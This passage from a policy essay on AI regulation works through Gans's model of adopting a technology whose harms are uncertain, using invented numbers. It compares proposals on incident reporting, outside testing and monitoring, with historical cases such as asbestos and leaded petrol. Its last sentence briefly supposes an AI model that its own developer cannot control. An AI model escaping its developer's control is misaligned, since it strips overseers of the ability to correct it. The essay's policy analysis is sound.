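*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the first point with the Challenger disaster. The engineers who warned against that launch had no large trials to draw on either, and officials still had to decide. Choosing to do nothing also relies on a probability, even if nobody states it. This is a good reason not to ignore rough estimates, but it doesn't make them precise enough to support a policy that is worthwhile at 8% and wasteful at 5%.

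When there is this little evidence, the outcome often depends on the default assumption. The forever-chemicals essay describes how American agencies in the 1970s reached very different estimates from the same studies, because each made its own assumptions about what the studies left unknown. For AI, the equivalent choice is whether a developer has to show that a model is safe or a regulator has to show that it is dangerous.

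### When use is the only way to learn

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if evidence arrives during the wait. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) examines this with a simple two-period model. The example below uses invented numbers but follows the model's logic.

Suppose a new technology brings benefits of $10 billion a year, and there is a 30% chance that it also does $40 billion of damage a year. If people adopt it, the expected net benefit in the first year is $10 billion − 0.3 × $40 billion = −$2 billion. By the end of that year, everyone knows whether it is harmful.

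If people can reverse the adoption, they keep the technology in the second year only if it is safe, which gives that year an expected value of 0.7 × $10 billion = $7 billion. The two-year total is +$5 billion, so a small expected loss in the first year is worth accepting to learn whether the technology is safe. If they can't reverse it, the first year's expected loss of $2 billion repeats, and the total is −$4 billion. If a year of perfect laboratory tests would reveal the harm without any public use, waiting gives $7 billion whether or not adoption is reversible.

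| How people discover the harm | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through wide use | +$5 billion | −$4 billion |
| Through a year of tests before release | +$7 billion | +$7 billion |

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time, and conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans assumes that only real use reveals the harm, and usually favours faster adoption when it is reversible. When adoption is irreversible, his model makes optimists more cautious, but can still favour limited early use by pessimists. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning over time with learning from use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise in which a regulator may require a limited trial before deciding whether to allow a full release.

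The earlier cases show why the assumption that harm appears promptly matters. With asbestos, decades without bad news about mesothelioma were very little evidence that it was safe. Adoption was also hard to reverse, since the asbestos stayed in buildings and the CFCs stayed in the air. Gans's argument works best for harms that show up quickly and stop when use stops, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. He largely sets aside catastrophic risks from far more advanced AI. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style essay, he accepts that AI's unintended effects will probably be hard to reverse, and recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

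### Reporting, outside access and monitoring

On these three practical questions the writers mostly agree.

| | Reporting | Outside access to data | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Require developers to register advanced models and report serious incidents | Require independent risk assessments | Require regular reports on uses and effects |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Disclose safety practices and test results | Encourage outside testing and protect researchers from legal action | Track harms as they occur |
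| Gans | No specific rule, but his argument needs harms to come to light quickly | Small experiments before wide use | Essential, with the power to withdraw a product |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Require reports of harmful events and protect whistleblowers | Transparency, audits and legal protection for researchers | Study how people actually use and misuse AI |

Narayanan also co-wrote the Science paper, so these are not separate camps. The entries for Gans are partly inferences from his model, since he says little about reporting.

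Governments have done less than this agreement might suggest. In February 2025, Casper and his co-authors compared six countries and the European Union on 15 measures for producing evidence. The EU had fully adopted nine and Britain one, and only the EU required monitoring reports after release. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. The EU's law requires providers of the models it considers riskiest to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty has important gaps and incidents like several in 2026 could go unreported.

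Such rules would have helped with leaded petrol, where nobody was required to carry out the further study that the 1926 committee asked for. They would help much less with a harm like nuclear winter, which nobody could fully observe until it happened. For AI risks of that kind, the useful evidence has to come from tests before release and from reports of near misses.

The agreement ends here, because Kapoor and Narayanan oppose licensing powerful models or banning open ones. They think competitors would catch up within months. They prefer defences that work no matter who has the technology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and securing hospitals' computers. They concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt AI, and that restricting access might help in the short run. Their proposals mainly target people who misuse AI, so the case for relying on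 these defences is weaker if the danger is a model that its own developer can't control.
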